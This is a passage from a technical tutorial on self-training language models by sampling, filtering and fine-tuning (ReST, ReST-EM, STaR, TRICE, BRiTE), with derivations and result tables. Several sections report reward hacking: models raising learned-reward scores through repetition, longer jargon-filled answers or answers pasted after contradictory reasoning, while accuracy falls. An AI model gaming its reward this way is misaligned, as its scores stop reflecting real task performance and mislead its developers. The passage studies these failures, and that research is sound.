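rounds, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the best and second-best rewards and $D$ is the starting probability of producing a best output. The bound for the original example is 10 rounds. Adding 10 lowers the ratio $r_1/r_2$ from 2 to 1.05, so its logarithm is close to zero and the bound becomes very large.

### Exponential weights and the KL penalty

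Repeated rounds multiply the weights together, as they did in the power rule for $r^T$. After $T$ exact rounds with exponential weights, the distribution is

$$p_T(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The same distribution maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

To find the solution, define $q_\beta(y) = p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the normalizing constant. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

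$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $q_\beta$. The distribution $q_\beta$ matches the result of $T$ rounds if $\beta = \alpha/T$. Researchers often call $\alpha$ and $\beta$ temperatures, though they are separate from the sampling temperature. Ferbach and colleagues' result for image generators is the case $\alpha = 1$.

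In the example, five exact rounds at $\alpha = 0.5$ end at the same probabilities as one round at $\alpha = 0.1$, with C at 0.984. A large $\alpha$ therefore keeps the model close to the original only if the developer also limits the number of rounds. For a language model with shared parameters, this match is only a rough guide.

### Why a low temperature wastes samples

Rejection sampling needs an acceptance probability of at most 1, but $e^{r/\alpha}$ is greater than 1 for any positive reward. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, state the standard remedy, which is to accept an output with probability

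$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ from every reward doesn't change which distribution the accepted samples follow, for the same reason that adding 10 made no difference.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the rule accepts 20% of the As, 37% of the Bs and every C, which is 31% of all samples. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it rejects almost every A and B, and the overall rate falls to 10%. The rate can't go much lower in this example because one sample in ten is a C. On a harder prompt, the model's best output might score only 0.5. The rule would then accept at most one sample in 148 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and one in 22,000 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

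Anil and colleagues say that developers usually avoid this waste by accepting a fixed fraction of the samples, as best-of-$n$ does. They prove that this also maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, but with a reshaped reward. If a developer keeps the better of two samples, for example, an output's effective reward is the logarithm of the share of outputs that score below it. This effective reward depends only on how the outputs rank, so the margin by which one output beats another makes no difference.

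### Reinforced Self-Training

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used rising thresholds to train translation models. Their models were small by current standards, and the method is now mainly of historical interest as the predecessor of ReST-EM, which uses binary rewards. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on human translations.
2. In the Grow step, sample many translations of each source sentence from the model and add them to the human ones.
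3. Score every translation with a learned reward model.
4. In the first Improve step, fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold.
5. In each later Improve step, raise the threshold and fine-tune the latest model on what remains of the same batch.

The process can then start again with a new Grow step. The reward model was MetricX, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence, without a human reference translation. Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and chose thresholds from 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. For German to English, they sampled 100 translations of each sentence at a temperature of 0.8, which produced 16 million samples. A Chinese-to-English dataset had 25 translations per sentence and 890 million samples.

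Gulcehre and colleagues argue that if every translation in the training set scores above the current model's average, a model that reproduces the training set will have a higher average. In theory, the intermediate thresholds are unnecessary because an exact M-step at the last threshold would give the same result. They help in practice because a high threshold leaves few samples and models quickly overfit small datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore started each Improve step from the previous model and lowered the learning rate. Reusing the batch for several rounds of fine-tuning also reduced the amount of sampling needed per round.

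The table gives the average reward for German-to-English translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that draws new samples throughout training.

| Method | Grow steps | Improve steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0 | 0 | 70.9 |
| ReST without filtering | 1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| ReST | 1 | 4 | 77.8 |
| ReST | 2 | 3 | 83.1 |
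| PPO | – | – | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added only 1.0 point, so most of the gain from the first batch came from filtering. A second Grow step added 5.3 points here but only 0.8 on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

A single threshold can leave a hard sentence with no translations. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping the top translations of each sentence, so that every sentence stays in the training set. The results were similar to those of a single threshold, and raising the cutoff beyond the 90th percentile brought little further gain.

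### Errors of learned reward models

The rewards in the table come from the same kind of model that selected the training data. When human raters scored the translations from 0 to 6, every version of ReST beat supervised training, but the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They preferred a single Grow step, although a second raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that the reward model became less reliable as the translations diverged from the original model's. They also noticed that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, regardless of its quality. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects further failures of MetricX and finds that they lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

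Over repeated rounds, exponential weights can compound these errors faster than weighting by the reward itself. Suppose the reward model scores an output at $r + e$ when the correct reward is $r$. After $T$ exact rounds with exponential weights, the error multiplies the output's weight by $\exp(Te/\alpha)$. An overestimate of 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$ multiplies it by 1.2 after one round and 7.4 after ten. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the factors are 2.7 and about 22,000.

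Raising a threshold has a similar effect. Suppose that out of 1,000 translations, 500 are good enough to pass a low threshold and 10 are good enough to pass a high one, and that each filter also wrongly admits 2% of the rest. The low threshold admits 500 translations correctly and 10 wrongly. The high threshold admits 10 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so two-thirds of the training set should have been filtered out. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a related argument about drawing more samples for each prompt. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, a problem the model cannot solve has a 4% chance of producing a false success in 4 samples and a 63% chance in 100.

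*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model adding the same constant to every score still ranks outputs correctly, so this error doesn't affect best-of-$n$ selection. Errors that favour particular kinds of output are harmful because training makes those outputs more common.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured this in a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. Over the full run, accuracy on a set of 320 examples fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. GRPO is a different algorithm from weighted fine-tuning, but both make high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate.

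*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a milder problem in an experiment with rejection sampling. It used a dataset of film reviews to compare an ordinary reward model with one trained adversarially to be more cautious. With 16 samples, the policy based on the ordinary model beat human-written responses 28.4% of the time, while the policy based on the cautious model beat them 38.2% of the time. With 128 samples, the figures were 34.2% and 36.8%. The ordinary model's errors therefore lowered quality, but drawing more samples did not make its results worse.

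Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest translations. Wolf and colleagues tested a similar remedy over four iterations of PPO, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each iteration, they collected new preferences on the latest model's outputs and trained a new reward model. The gap between learned and true reward tended to shrink, and training on the preferences from all iterations together worked much better than the alternatives. But the gains diminished after three iterations for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every version.

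## ReST-EM: repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

In December 2023, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) to problems where an answer checker or unit tests can mark each output as correct or incorrect. These checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. With a binary reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same outputs, so they dropped ReST's rising thresholds and fine-tuned only once on each batch of samples. They called the method ReST-EM and justified it with the EM derivation.

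### The algorithm and its settings

Each round uses the latest model and a fixed set of training problems:

1. Show the model a few worked examples followed by a problem, and sample a fixed number of solutions.
2. Score each solution 1 or 0 with the verifier.
3. Keep the correct solutions, up to a maximum of 10 per problem.
4. Fine-tune the base model, meaning the model from before the first round, on these solutions. Stop when the reward on a separate validation set no longer improves.

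The fine-tuned model then generates the samples for the next round. Because step 4 always starts from the base model, each round's model affects the next one only through the samples it generates.

| | MATH | APPS (introductory level) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Programming |
| Verifier | Known final answers | Test cases |
| Training problems | 7,500 | 2,342 |
| Samples per problem | 32 | 64 |
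| Samples per round | 240,000 | About 150,000 |

On both datasets, the sampling temperature was 0.7 and the model chose each token from the 40 most likely ones.

The limit of 10 solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the training set. If the model has a pass rate of 0.9 on one MATH problem and 0.1 on another, 32 samples give about 29 correct solutions to the first and 3 to the second. The limit reduces their relative weight in training from about 9:1 to about 3:1. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, fine-tuned a small model on every distinct correct solution it produced for 100 counting problems. The 34 hardest problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions.

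### Results with PaLM 2

The models were versions of PaLM 2, an older Google family. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small model, PaLM 2-S, and by 6.34 for the large one, PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a small model for code, and by 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues concluded that the method works better on larger models. But the gains of the small and large models differ by less than a point, which is weak evidence without repeated runs. Their better argument is that the larger models started from higher scores, where further gains are usually harder.

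The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k (the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct) than the base model for every $k$ tested, and the gap was typically largest at $k=1$. Majority voting, which samples many solutions and picks the most common final answer, scored 48.82% with the fine-tuned model and 44.02% with the base model, using 64 samples per MATH problem. The base model with voting beat the fine-tuned model's best single-answer score of 41.9%, but it needed 64 samples per question instead of one.

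The largest gains came on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Training on MATH also raised scores on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. Neither training dataset caused a major loss on a suite of 23 varied reasoning tasks. Training on just 1,000 MATH problems improved results significantly.

### Overfitting in the second round

Accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, test accuracy improved little after the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered accuracy on the test set and HumanEval, a separate collection of programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting and noted that APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

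Restarting from the base model should limit overfitting, because no model trains on the same problems for more than one round. Overfitting can still carry over through the training data, because the samples in the second round come from a model that has already trained on those problems. If that model has memorized a solution that passes the tests, it will reproduce that solution often, and the filter will keep it.

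This result doesn't contradict the EM guarantee, which covers only the training problems. Developers can protect against it by using the validation set to choose the number of rounds as well as the length of fine-tuning. On APPS, this would probably have led them to stop after the first round.

### One large round or several smaller ones

Since later rounds can cause overfitting, a developer might prefer to draw all the samples from the base model in one round. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH by collecting three times as many solutions per problem from PaLM 2-L and fine-tuning once. This model scored 40.3%, compared with 41% after two rounds of ReST-EM and 41.9% after three.

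Several rounds can solve problems that one large round misses, because the model improves between rounds. In the earlier example, training on other problems raised a problem's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.05, which gave 32 samples an 81% chance of including a correct solution. At the original pass rate, 96 samples have only a 62% chance.

However, the measured advantage of three rounds is only 1.6 points. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points. Training again with different random samples could also change the result. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this when training on 4,000 problems produced a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. They said repeating the experiment to measure the variation would be too expensive.

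*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning with different random seeds for training and data selection, and accuracy on hard problems varied by 4 to 8 points. That experiment used a different task and a much smaller model, so the range may not apply to PaLM 2-L. But the result makes it hard to rely on a difference of 1.6 points between single runs, or on the small differences between rounds on MATH.

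### Human solutions and generated ones

ReST-EM also beat supervised fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with the two datasets. This comparison favours the generated data, because that data can include up to 10 solutions per problem, while the human data usually has one. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which they had at least one correct generated solution. They trained one model on one human solution per problem and another on one randomly chosen generated solution per problem. The model trained on generated solutions still did better.

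They suggested that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would already write. A human solution may skip steps or use unfamiliar notation, so raising its probability can require larger changes to the model. The test left out the roughly 2,500 problems that had no correct generated solution, where human solutions were the only training data available, so it does not show that human solutions are worse on every problem.

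Singh and colleagues also trained PaLM 2-S on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L, which is called distillation. One PaLM 2-L solution per problem worked better than the human solutions, even though the PaLM 2-L solutions covered fewer problems. Several solutions per problem worked better than running ReST-EM on PaLM 2-S's own samples, which they attributed to PaLM 2-L having solved more of the training problems. The result suggests that resemblance to the model's own writing is not all that matters. A developer with access to a stronger model may therefore do better by sampling from it, although the EM derivation for the smaller model no longer applies.

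### Restarting from the base model

The original ReST fine-tunes the latest model in every round. Singh and colleagues compared this with restarting from the base model each time, using PaLM 2-S* and APPS. The two versions scored similarly on APPS, but the restarted one did substantially better on HumanEval. They attributed the difference to drift, in which a model trained on one kind of problem for several rounds can lose some of its ability on others.

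If the M-step were exact and training always reached the same optimum, restarting would make no difference. In practice, fine-tuning stops early, so the starting point matters. The earlier model must choose algebra with the same probability on two problems, although trial and error can solve only one of them and algebra can solve both. Suppose fine-tuning moves the probability of choosing algebra only halfway from its starting value to the target set by the E-step.

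| Probability of algebra | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the latest model | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.789 | 1 |
| Restarting from the base model | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.667 |

With restarts, the target rises each round, but training always starts again from 0.5. The model stops improving at two-thirds, although the samples still favour algebra. Restarting therefore limits how far the model drifts from the base model, which can also limit how much it improves.

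A restart can even make the model worse. If fine-tuning covered only a fifth of the distance in the second round, the probability of algebra would be 0.563, lower than after the first round. Developers could detect this by checking whether the new model fits held-out correct samples at least as well as the previous one. The validation check in ReST-EM measures reward directly, which is more useful for deciding when to stop, but it does not ensure that a new round improves on the last.

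Later comparisons do not settle which version is better. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran both versions on Mistral-7B, with answer matching as the verifier. All figures are percentages, and pass@1 here uses greedy decoding.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| ReST-EM (restarting) | 22.8 | 60.0 | 40.5 | 89.9 |
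| Continuing | 24.2 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 88.9 |

Continuing gave better single answers on both datasets. But when Zeng and colleagues used the newer Llama-3.1-8B and added a reward model to the verifier, restarting scored higher, with 28.2% against 27.2% on MATH and 60.2% against 55.3% on GSM8K. They still recommend continuing, because restarting becomes impractical when the dataset is large or new problems keep arriving.

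*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that starting from an already fine-tuned model gave, on average, 96% of the performance of starting from the base model. Restarting from the base model may also have a drawback. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models with 150 million parameters had learned several solution formats in pretraining, and repeated rounds from the base model shifted them towards one format more slowly than PPO did. The paper suggests that the restart caused the slower shift, which fits the algebra example. The restarted models also scored consistently below those trained with PPO, but PPO differs in other ways too, so the restart may not explain that gap.

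### How sampling can remove correct solutions

Unlike the restart, which affects the M-step, the sampling settings affect the E-step. With a binary reward, an exact E-step preserves the relative proportions of the correct solutions, but sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes them. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts a problem with algebra 80% of the time and with a diagram 20% of the time, that both approaches always lead to the right answer, and that the choice depends on a single token. At a temperature of 0.7, the model starts with algebra 88% of the time. If fine-tuning reproduces the samples exactly, the new model starts with algebra 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. Sampling from it at 0.7 raises the share to 94%, and a third round raises it to 98%.

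The verifier does not affect this change because it accepts both approaches. Restarting does not prevent it either if the model fits the new samples exactly. Stopping fine-tuning earlier would make the change smaller. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens adds to the change because it excludes any solution that needs a less likely token.

The limit of 10 solutions per problem can also remove rare approaches. If the 10 are chosen at random, each approach keeps its expected share, but a rare one is more likely to be missing entirely. For example, suppose an easy problem has 29 correct solutions, and each correct solution has a 5% chance of using a particular approach. The chance that the approach is absent is 23% for all 29 solutions and 60% for a random 10. The model can still learn the approach from other problems, but if it is missing from all of them, the model is less likely to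 use it in the next round.

Singh and colleagues saw no such loss in pass@k, which improved at every $k$ they tested. But pass@k measures variety only indirectly. It requires just one correct solution among the $k$ samples, so a model can lose several ways of solving a problem without lowering its pass@k, provided it keeps one that works.

### Plateaus and diversity in later studies

In most later studies, the first round brought the largest gain. Zeng and colleagues found that repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved quickly at first and then stagnated, whether or not training restarted each round. In *OptProver* (2026), a model's accuracy at writing formal mathematical proofs rose sharply in the first round and by less in each later one, as the remaining problems became harder.

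Chaudhry tested three rounds in 2026 on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers, then compute a number from the result. Each round continued from the previous one and drew 64 samples for each of 73 problems. Test accuracy averaged 70.1% over three training runs, compared with 66.9% for a single round and 67.3% for the model before fine-tuning. Repeating gained 3.2 points, but running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO reached 77.8% on the same problems, with more samples and far more frequent updates.

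Part of an early gain can come from formatting. Chaudhry trained one model with a reward for stating an explicit final answer, whether or not it was correct. The accuracy of its sampled outputs rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than a single round of training on correct solutions achieved. But its greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, so it had not become better at the task. A model learns a format quickly, which would help explain why the first round often produces the largest gain.

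Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which the model judges its own solutions without access to the known answers. On GSM8K, the benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones, an error that an answer checker would prevent.

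Solutions can become less varied even when the filter keeps only those with correct answers. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of distinct equations among correct solutions to MATH problems fell sharply over nine rounds. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature cannot be the only cause. In their comparison on Mistral-7B, ReST-EM raised pass@1 on MATH by 5.8 points over supervised fine-tuning, while pass@32 fell by 0.8. With only 500 test problems, that drop could be chance, but pass@32 clearly did not improve along with pass@1. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) called this pattern "self-improvement reversal" and found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem could also decline as pass@1 rose.

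Chaudhry's results are less informative on this point because the untrained model already solved 98 of the 100 test problems within 64 attempts, which left almost no room for improvement. None of the main training methods, including GRPO, raised that figure.

*Break Step* (2026) studies self-training loops that reuse the same random seed for sampling in each generation. The models continue texts, and each generation fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the previous generation's filtered outputs. The vocabulary of the outputs still became less varied, faster in some models than in others, so restarting from the base weights is not enough to prevent a loss of variety. The reused seed may have contributed to this loss, and the filter judged general quality instead of correctness, so the effect may differ in ordinary training on mathematics or code.

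Outright collapse seems more likely when a model also generates the training problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) examined R-Zero, a self-play method that generates its own mathematics problems. R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between the third and fifth rounds. A modified version that penalized repeated problems and repeated skills improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. ReST-EM avoids this failure because it uses a fixed set of problems with known answers, but the model gets no new problems once it has learned what it can from that set.

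Zeng and colleagues instead tried to preserve variety by changing the sampling settings between rounds. Before each round, their method tests several temperatures and reward thresholds on 600 training problems. It chooses the pair that yields enough different correct solutions per problem and few incorrect ones. The chosen temperature was 0.5 in the first round, when correct solutions were scarce, and mostly around 1.1 in later rounds, when the problem was too little variety. Compared with using fixed settings with the same kind of reward model, this raised pass@1 on MATH from 23.2% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 62.6% to 67.2%.

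## Sampling reasoning when the correct answer is known

ReST-EM learns nothing from problems the model never solves, which made up about a third of the training set on MATH. The dataset includes the correct answers to these problems, but the verifier uses them only to check finished solutions. Other methods give the model the correct answer during sampling, or use it to train a better sampler, so that hard problems can also supply training data. EM specifies which distribution the samples should follow, but a model given the answer usually samples from a different one.

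### The rationale as the hidden variable

A model that reasons first writes a rationale, the text in which it works through the problem, and then gives a final answer. The derivation so far treated the whole output as the hidden variable. We can instead split the output into a rationale $z$ and a final answer $a$, and write $a^*$ for the correct answer. The pass rate is then a sum over rationales:

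$$p_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

The question and the correct answer are the observed data, and the rationale is the part that nobody recorded. The E-step infers it with Bayes' rule:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x, a^*) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(a^* \mid x)}.$$

Statisticians call this the posterior distribution. It gives more probability to rationales that the model is likely to write and that lead to the correct answer. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer, so they set $p_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$ to 1 or 0. The posterior is then the same as the reward-weighted distribution for a binary reward. The E-step therefore has the same target as before, but knowing the correct answer provides more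 ways to sample from it.

### Sampling until the first success

The simplest way is to keep trying. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, describe it as rejection sampling with a budget of $M$ attempts:

1. Show the model the question and sample a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, keep the output and move on to the next question.
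3. Otherwise try again. After $M$ failures, leave the question out.

The first correct output is an exact sample from the posterior, because the attempts are independent and the filter removes only wrong answers. However, hard questions can take many attempts. With no limit, a question with a pass rate of 0.5 takes two attempts on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 takes 100. With a limit of five attempts, the easier question enters the training set 97% of the time and the harder one 5%.

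### STaR: revealing the answer after a failure

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave the model a hint when it failed. Their Self-Taught Reasoner works as follows:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and a question, and generate one rationale and answer by greedy decoding.
2. If the answer is correct, keep the output.
3. If not, add the correct answer to the prompt and ask for a rationale again. Keep the new output if it ends in the correct answer.
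4. Remove the hints from the prompts and fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is very weak by current standards. CommonsenseQA, one of the datasets, has five answer options per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
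| Worked examples only, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without rationales | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, where hinted rationales covered 8.5% of the training questions. On GSM8K, hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, and the gain was 0.6 points. The hinted version also ran for ten more rounds on GSM8K, so the hints may have contributed nothing to that gain.

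Hints helped most with adding long numbers. Before training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round of training with hints raised this to 32%. The model also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

### Why a hinted rationale is not a posterior sample

Yao and colleagues point out that the posterior and a hinted prompt give different distributions over rationales, although both depend on the question and the correct answer. The posterior includes only rationales that lead to the correct answer, in the same relative proportions as when the model writes without help. A model that sees the answer in its prompt can write rationales that it would almost never have written otherwise.

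Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 20% of the time. Half of its correct outputs contain sound reasoning, and nearly all the others are lucky guesses. Very rarely, the model argues for one option and then gives a different one, which happens to be right. When the prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, the model argues for a wrong option and then gives the right one half the time, because it copies the hint.

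| Rationale | Probability without hint | Posterior | Probability with hint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Lucky guess | 0.099 | 0.495 | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| Answer contradicts reasoning | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Wrong answer | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | – |

The filter accepts every hinted output in this example, so half the training data would contain reasoning that contradicts its own answer. Exact EM can still use these samples if it treats the hinted model as a proposal distribution and gives each one the weight

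$$w(z) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, a^*)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the rationale under the hinted prompt. To compute the weight, a developer runs the model on the finished text with and without the hint. Multiplying the last two columns of the table gives back the first, and normalizing the result gives the posterior. The average weight is 0.2, the pass rate without the hint.

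Zelikman and colleagues noted that the hinted model could serve as a proposal distribution, but STaR does not apply importance weights. Lucky guesses would remain even with these weights, because they make up almost half of the posterior. EM favours any reasoning that ends in the correct answer, whether or not it is sound.

The weights are also hard to use on long texts because each is a product over tokens. If the log-probability of each token in a hinted rationale is typically 0.05 lower under the unhinted model than under the hinted one, the weight is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, for a 100-token rationale and about 0.00005 for a 200-token one. The 100-token rationale then counts about 148 times as much, even if both are equally good.

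Phan and colleagues ran into this problem with reweighted wake-sleep, a method that applies these weights while also training the sampler that sees the answer. Rationales became shorter until some runs produced none. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the sampler then learned to write what the model would have written without seeing the answer and add the correct answer at the end. In a problem about renovating a house, it calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, $70,000.

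They measured this sampler's KL divergence from the unhinted model, which was 0.61 nats up to the final answer and 42.5 nats in the answer itself. A weight based on the answer's divergence would be around $10^{-19}$, so the correction should remove such samples. But the method normalizes the weights over each question's samples. If all of them have pasted answers, normalization scales the tiny weights back up to sum to one.

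Without weights, the EM guarantee is not useful for such a sampler. The sampler's total divergence from the unhinted model is about 43 nats. If all its answers are correct and the pass rate is 0.5, its divergence from the posterior is about 42 nats, so the inequality for an inexact E-step would allow the probability of success to fall by a factor of $e^{42}$.

### TRICE: one stored rationale per question

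Phan and colleagues instead chose Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw a sequence of samples, each depending on the last, whose distribution approaches a target. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one rationale for each training question:

1. Fill the memory with one rationale per question, sampled with or without a hint.
2. Take a batch of questions and sample one new rationale for each from the current model, without a hint.
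3. If the new rationale gives the correct answer, replace the stored one with it. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Take one gradient step that makes the stored correct rationales more likely, skipping questions that have none.
5. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

If a stored rationale already follows the posterior, it still does after step 3, because a correct new rationale is a posterior sample and a failed attempt leaves the old one in place. The hint can influence a question's stored rationale only until the first correct new rationale replaces it.

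Hard questions therefore stay in training, but their rationales become outdated as the model changes. On GSM8K, TRICE visited each question about 86 times. A question with a constant pass rate of 0.5 would get a new rationale about 43 times, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 would usually get one or none. Phan and colleagues expect the error to shrink as accuracy rises and the model changes more slowly.

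TRICE also learns from failures through a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that reduces the noise in an estimate. Write $g(z)$ for the gradient of a rationale's log-probability, $\tilde z$ for the new rationale and $z'$ for the one in memory after step 3. The gradient estimate for a question is then

$$g(z') - \beta\, g(\tilde z).$$

The second term averages to zero over the model's own samples, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient. TRICE sets $\beta$ to the fraction of new rationales for the other questions in the batch that were correct. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the new rationale is correct, $z'$ and $\tilde z$ are the same, and the two terms combine into a gradient one-tenth the size. If the new rationale is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored rationale with weight 1 and lowers that of the new one with weight 0.9. As the model approaches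 perfect accuracy on the training questions, the noise in the estimate falls to zero.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE by tuning PaLM 2-M on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training questions in this experiment. They used prompt tuning, which adjusts a set of vectors placed before the question and leaves the model's own parameters fixed. The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding.

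| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers without rationales | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human rationales | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, 4 samples | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Starting from human-written example rationales raised TRICE's accuracy to 76.7% on BIG-Bench Hard and 77.7% on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling. The advantage is clearer on BIG-Bench Hard; on GSM8K, rejection sampling did at least as well as the best version of TRICE.

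STaR did poorly partly because it memorized its own rationales. On 19 of the 27 tasks, its final training loss was below 0.01 per rationale, so it reproduced the stored text with about 99% probability. Greedy decoding would then generate nearly the same training set in the next round. STaR also had no valid rationale for 20% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

### BRiTE: training a model to produce the rationales

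TRICE still has to wait for the model to succeed without help. Another option is to train a separate sampler to produce rationales from the posterior, as *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) did before fine-tuning a language model on the results. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BRiTE*, train the sampler with reinforcement learning:

1. Train a second model, $q$, to write rationales that the current model considers likely to occur together with the correct answer.
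2. Sample rationales from $q$ for the training questions.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the questions, the sampled rationales and the correct answers.

The reward in step 1 is $\log p_\theta(z, a^* \mid x)$, the log-probability that the current model gives to the rationale followed by the correct answer. The objective also includes an entropy bonus, $-\log q(z)$, which encourages variety. Averaged over $q$, the reward and the bonus add up to the evidence lower bound, which is highest when $q$ equals the posterior, so maximizing this objective with reinforcement learning carries out the E-step. Without the bonus, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the most probable rationale for each question.

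The sampler can start learning before any sampled rationale leads to a correct answer. If the correct answer has probability 0.01 after one rationale and 0.001 after an equally likely one, the first rationale receives a higher reward, even though both usually fail. For programming tasks, this version of BRiTE needs a reference solution but no unit tests. However, every E-step requires its own reinforcement-learning run. An imperfect sampler may also leave out some correct rationales, because the bound penalizes these omissions only lightly.

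Zhong and colleagues compared BRiTE with fine-tuning on human rationales and with rejection sampling, which drew 30 rationales per question and trained on a correct one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K: human | GSM8K: rejection | GSM8K: BRiTE | MATH: human | MATH: rejection | MATH: BRiTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.8 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
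| Gemma-1.1-7B | 57.5 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
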